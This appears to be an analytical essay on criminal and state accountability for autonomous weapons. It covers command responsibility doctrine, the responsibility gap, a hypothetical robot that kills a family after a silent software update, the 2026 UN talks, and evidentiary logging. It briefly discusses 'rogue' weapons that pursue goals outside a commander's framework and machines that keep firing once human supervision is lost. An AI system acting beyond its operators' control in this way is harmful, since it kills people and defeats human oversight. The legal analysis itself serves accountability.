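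Effective control means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's trial judges listed ten signs of such control. Some fit a robot well, such as the power to give orders or to send forces into a fight and withdraw them, but the power to promote people and the commander's standing as the face of a movement's ideology do not. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the list applies to weapons. Spadaro replies that officers make the same decisions about everything in their arsenal, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates.

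Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control also weakens as autonomy grows. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so whoever launched the worm could not reach it once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias would also rule out command responsibility for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the commander's framework, though not for one that misprocesses an order. Their extension is therefore weakest for highly autonomous machines, the cases in which courts would most need it.

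The knowledge element is easier to apply to machines. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that the commander had information that should have prompted concern. Under the Rome Statute's "should have known" test, failing to ask can satisfy the element. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a commander cannot plead ignorance of the technology and must question what the machine reports. If the weapon mistook a civilian target for a military one in an exercise, the commander should have known that it might do so again. A commander who ignored a software update that made the weapon better at telling the two apart could also meet the test. But the standard is what a reasonable commander would have known, and nobody can foresee every way an adaptive system will respond to a new environment.

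A commander can also prevent a machine's crimes by having it tested, restricting it, watching it and switching it off. A machine cannot be punished, so Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the word "repress", which the Bemba judges read broadly enough to include restraining and holding back. On that reading, the commander represses a machine's crimes by withdrawing it until somebody has fixed the fault. Spadaro objects that a superior must be able to discipline an offender or send the case to court. Since no one can do either to a robot, she concludes that the commander never had effective control in the legal sense. Her conclusion goes too far, because the judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent, repress *or* refer crimes, and a captain who can switch off a robot can prevent its crimes.

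A bigger obstacle is that a machine's wrongful act may not be a crime. A superior answers for crimes, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias first suggest that software might have knowledge and intent as defined in the Rome Statute, since software can register a fact and predict a consequence with near certainty. But they prefer to argue that the wrongful act is enough to hold the commander responsible. If a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, he may escape punishment, but a commander who let it happen can still be guilty. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions among people, whereas no machine ever has a guilty mind.

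Her argument is stronger, partly because killing civilians is not always a war crime. An attack on a lawful target can kill bystanders, and a gunner can mistake a farm truck for an army truck. The act becomes the crime of attacking civilians only if somebody meant to attack them. Without the requirement of intent, a court could not tell a crime from an accident, and a commander might go to prison for an accident.

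The extension would also have the odd result that a captain who carelessly shelled a farmhouse would commit no war crime under the Rome Statute, while one who carelessly sent out a robot that shelled it would. This is because the ICC convicts someone of attacking civilians only if that person acted with intent and knowledge, but it can convict a superior who merely should have known. Buchan and Tsagourias reduce the unfairness by treating command responsibility as a failure of the commander's own duty, as the Yugoslav tribunal did, rather than as a share in the subordinate's crime. But states that want to punish negligent deployment could define it as an offence, which would be more honest than having judges call a weapon a subordinate.

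None of this protects a company commander whose squad leader deliberately uses a robot to murder civilians. The squad leader is a human subordinate who has committed a crime, so the ordinary rule applies.

### Command responsibility as a design test

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine differently, in a way that does not require the machine to be a subordinate. He proposes defining meaningful human control as what officers must be able to do with a weapon in order to command responsibly. They must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their troops, restrict at least where and when it operates, and, if it does something unexpected, find out why.

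Miller's example resembles Wood's anti-tank weapon, but this one mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. On a road far from any town, limits on time and place may again be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians away. Nearer a town, Miller would have the commander mark hospitals, religious buildings and crowded districts as places the weapon may not fire on. If it cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person has to supervise it there.

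Miller says that if the attack is lawful only because someone is supervising the weapon, the commander must be able to instruct it in advance to stop attacking if the link fails. If the weapon cannot store such an instruction, the commander should plan as though nobody were supervising it.

This test is more useful to an army than the dispute about subordinates, because engineers and officers can apply it before anyone dies. It also fits how officers already control fire, with boundaries, timings and protected sites. But it describes what a commander must be able to do, and a court will still have to decide how to treat a commander who had all these means and used them badly.

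### When the order itself is the crime

A commander can be directly liable for sending the machine out. This liability does not depend on anyone else committing a crime, so it does not matter whether the machine counts as a subordinate. If a captain launches a weapon to kill civilians, or knowing that it will kill them, she has committed the crime herself.

The case is harder if the captain is reckless, meaning she knows there is a serious risk that the weapon will attack civilians and takes that risk anyway. The ICC requires virtual certainty about the consequence, so recklessness is not enough, as Buchan and Tsagourias note. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the Red Cross commentary cited by Spadaro. A national court that applies the Protocol might therefore convict a captain whom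 the ICC would acquit, though the United States has not ratified the Protocol.

People who plan an attack must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. Breaking this rule is not in itself an international crime, according to Spadaro, though the state may be responsible for the breach. Many armies can punish the officer for dereliction of duty under their own military law, and this will often be the most realistic charge. A signed advance control directive would be useful evidence of which risks the commander had accepted.

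### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 article *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. He assumes that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what a learning system will do. The commanding officer took a risk, but did not choose the victims and could not have controlled the choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, whose commanders cannot fully control them and who understand too little to be blamed themselves.

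The usual reply is that people choose to pay for an autonomous weapon, train its software, test it, certify it and send it to war. On this view the weapon is a sophisticated tool, and these people share responsibility for what it does, as they would for a guided missile.

The reply shows that people caused the death, but not that any of them was at fault, since a dozen people may each have made a reasonable decision. Still, Sparrow's argument depends on a commander being blameless for sending out an unpredictable weapon, which should be rare. Buchan and Tsagourias say that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they have not tested or cannot control or reliably predict. The moral case against the person who used the machine therefore gets stronger as the machine becomes less predictable.

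The remaining gap is the case in which a well-tested machine fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. Miller compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of a hidden fault, which is a tragedy but probably not a violation. He adds that this excuse works only the first time. The commander must then have the incident investigated, and if the accidents continue and nobody acts, they are no longer unforeseeable. Spadaro likewise says the first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice.

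The excuse may last longer than that for software that recognises targets, because it can fail in more ways than a bomb's guidance can. It may fail at dusk one month and in snow the next, and an update can bring new faults, so each failure could count as a first accident.

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap. He points to the biases and emotions that lead people to make mistakes, and expects autonomous weapons to target more accurately. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) argues against him that the gap is real, describing it as the difficulty of convicting people who had little or no control over the targeting. Both can be right, since a machine might halve the number of civilians killed and still leave nobody to answer for a larger share of the remaining deaths.

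### A tractor on the quarry road

Suppose a company commander orders a squad leader to stop enemy trucks from supplying a quarry overnight, so that the garrison there will withdraw. The commander adds that families are leaving a nearby village and that the squad must not endanger them. The squad leader sends an armed ground robot to cover the road. She watches through its camera and can veto any shot. At 2110 jamming cuts the link. At 2114 the robot's software classifies a tractor and trailer as an army truck, and the robot fires, killing four members of a family.

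The squad leader had expected the robot to hold fire if it lost its link, as it would have done until six weeks earlier. The maker then changed this default in an update, so that the robot would keep attacking whatever type of target the operator had last approved. The change appeared on page 31 of the release notes. The army's test centre had certified the robot after daylight trials, and it approved the update without new trials.

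The **squad leader** did not mean to attack civilians and did not know that the robot would, so she has committed no war crime. Her position would be much worse if her training had covered the new default, because she would have known both that the robot could fire unsupervised and that families might use the road. A national court might call sending it out reckless, and her army could more easily charge her with dereliction.

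The legal theories disagree about the **company commander**. Spadaro holds that a superior's liability derives from a subordinate's crime, and the squad leader committed none, so the prosecutor would have to look for a charge based on the commander's own conduct. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the robot may itself be the subordinate. The court would then ask whether the commander had effective control during the four minutes of jamming and should have known about the new default. If another company had reported the same behaviour a week earlier and the report was unread in the commander's inbox, that would be strong evidence that the commander should have known.

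Mission command makes the commander's position less clear. The order set the goal and left the method to the squad leader, who chose the robot. The warning about families helps the commander as evidence of precaution, but it also suggests that the commander expected families to be there. An inquiry should ask whether the commander knew that the squad might use an armed robot, and whether the company had any rule about lost links.

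The **certifier** approved an update that changed when the robot could fire, without testing it. Buchan and Tsagourias place people who authorise weapons outside command responsibility, since they do not command the weapon in the operation. The army can still discipline them. Miller considers a similar case, in which higher authority gives a commander an inaccurate account of a weapon's reliability. The higher commander may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly, but the lower one remains liable for anything he or she should have known anyway.

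The **maker** is unlikely to be tried for a war crime. A prosecutor would have to show that a programmer had the necessary state of mind and that the programmer's work caused the crime. Spadaro adds that the work must be sufficiently linked to an armed conflict, which is hard to show if the code was written before the war. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat an outside programmer as a joint commander only in very exceptional circumstances, when the programmer controls how the weapon operates and the commander relies on this without question. Changing one default setting probably would not give a programmer that degree of control.

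That leaves a claim for compensation, which American law also makes difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The maker's lawyers would argue that page 31 gave such a warning.

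The family may do better with a claim against the **state**, which is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if the attack broke the law. They would still have to prove a breach, such as a failure to take precautions. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. This would compensate victims but do little for people who want a culprit punished.

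If nobody knew about the new default, probably no one goes to prison, which is the responsibility gap Sparrow described. But the deaths followed from an untested update and a notice that nobody read, not from an inexplicable choice by the machine. An army can make named people responsible for testing updates and reading notices, and punish them if they neglect those jobs.

Now suppose the commander learns what happened and lets the same robot out the next night on the same settings, and it kills again. The commander can no longer call the deaths unforeseeable, and a military court could convict for recklessness or dereliction. The ICC might still acquit, because the commander knew that more deaths were possible but was far from virtually certain of them.

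### The rules at the end of 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Miller explains that American diplomats prefer this language to "meaningful human control", which they consider ambiguous. They want machines to carry out the intentions of the people who use them, whether or not a person controls each action.

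The revision changed "a human operator" to "an operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The current definition, which Devitt quotes, covers weapons that a person supervises and can override, so it would include the quarry robot. This classification matters because, under the 2012 version, a *semi*-autonomous weapon that lost contact could not go on to attack targets that no authorised person had selected. That rule would not have applied to the quarry robot, which could fire without approval even with a working link.

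A directive is an instruction to the department, not a criminal law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that US domestic and treaty obligations also "essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force". Those obligations do not settle which person is responsible or for what offence.

The UN talks have got no further on that question. In 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the talks take place, agreed that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). In March 2026 the draft under discussion still included the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this and added that accountability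 means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. The quarry case supports this, since the squad leader escapes conviction largely because she had lost control and did not know what the robot would do.

The draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows the amount of control to vary with the circumstances, as in Miller's example of the road and the town, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether a veto over a jammable link was enough. The phrase also lost force as the talks went on:

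- In November 2024, a draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.
- The phrase was still in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) that December brought. The chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records.
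- The group's final report, from September 2026, refers to "control and human judgment". UN transcripts show Greece accepting the new wording although it preferred the old.

Turkey put on record that the new words create no legal standard beyond existing law, according to another UN transcript.

The convention's review conference then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On the last night in Geneva, at about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United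 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three.

The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Russia and the United States can still block a binding text when the drafting ends, so this route is unlikely to produce a treaty before 2029. Until then, a court trying the quarry case would have to use existing law.

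### Logs and records

Every charge in the quarry case depends on what somebody knew and when. An inquiry would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The commander's order, the machine's version of it, and who approved that version | Whether anyone authorised this kind of attack |
| The software version and settings, with the name of whoever changed them | Who chose what the robot does without a link |
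| Test results and warnings, and when each person received them | What the squad leader, commander and certifier knew |
| Raw sensor data, and how the software classified the target | Why the robot fired on a tractor |
| The state of the link, and what the operator's screen showed | Whether anyone could have stepped in |
| Earlier faults in all robots of the type | Whether the failure was foreseeable |

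The first three records are mostly kept in offices, so an army could fit its robots with excellent recorders and still be unable to prove who read page 31. The fault record has to cover every unit, because a company that sees only its own incidents will treat a fault already known elsewhere as new.

The robot should store its sensor data on board in a form that survives the robot's destruction, since a jammed link cannot carry the data. Someone outside the unit should keep a sealed copy of the log, because the people whose actions it records have reasons to alter it. All the clocks must agree. If the robot's clock is five minutes fast, the log will show that it fired at 2119, well after the operator lost the picture, and investigators could draw the wrong conclusion about who was watching.

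Too much data can make it harder to prove what a commander knew. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a court cannot infer that knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. A commander who receives ten thousand lines of reports an hour has a good defence. The system should therefore send a short alert about anything that looks like an attack on civilians, and record whether anybody opened it.

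Investigators also need to know why the software fired. Miller wrote in 2021 that reconstructing the causes of an AI system's action was difficult, if not impossible. He thought an army that could not do this would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. A written explanation from the software is weak evidence, because it may not match the process that led to the shot. Replaying the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software is better, but this works only if the army has kept that version. Investigators can then remove the trailer from the image, or brighten the scene, and see whether the robot still classifies the tractor as a truck.

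*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* warns against confusing traceability with accountability. The log may prove that the test centre approved the update in four minutes, but someone with authority over the centre still has to judge whether that was negligent and act on that judgment.

Records also have to pass from one commander to the next. Courts have generally refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes committed under their predecessors. Buchan and Tsagourias would make an exception and require a new commander who learns of a weapon's past crimes to have it reassessed, reprogrammed or withdrawn. Even without that exception, a commander who inherits the quarry robot and sends it out again may be liable for what it does next. The handover should therefore include the robot's fault record, and the new commander should sign for that record before sending the robot out.
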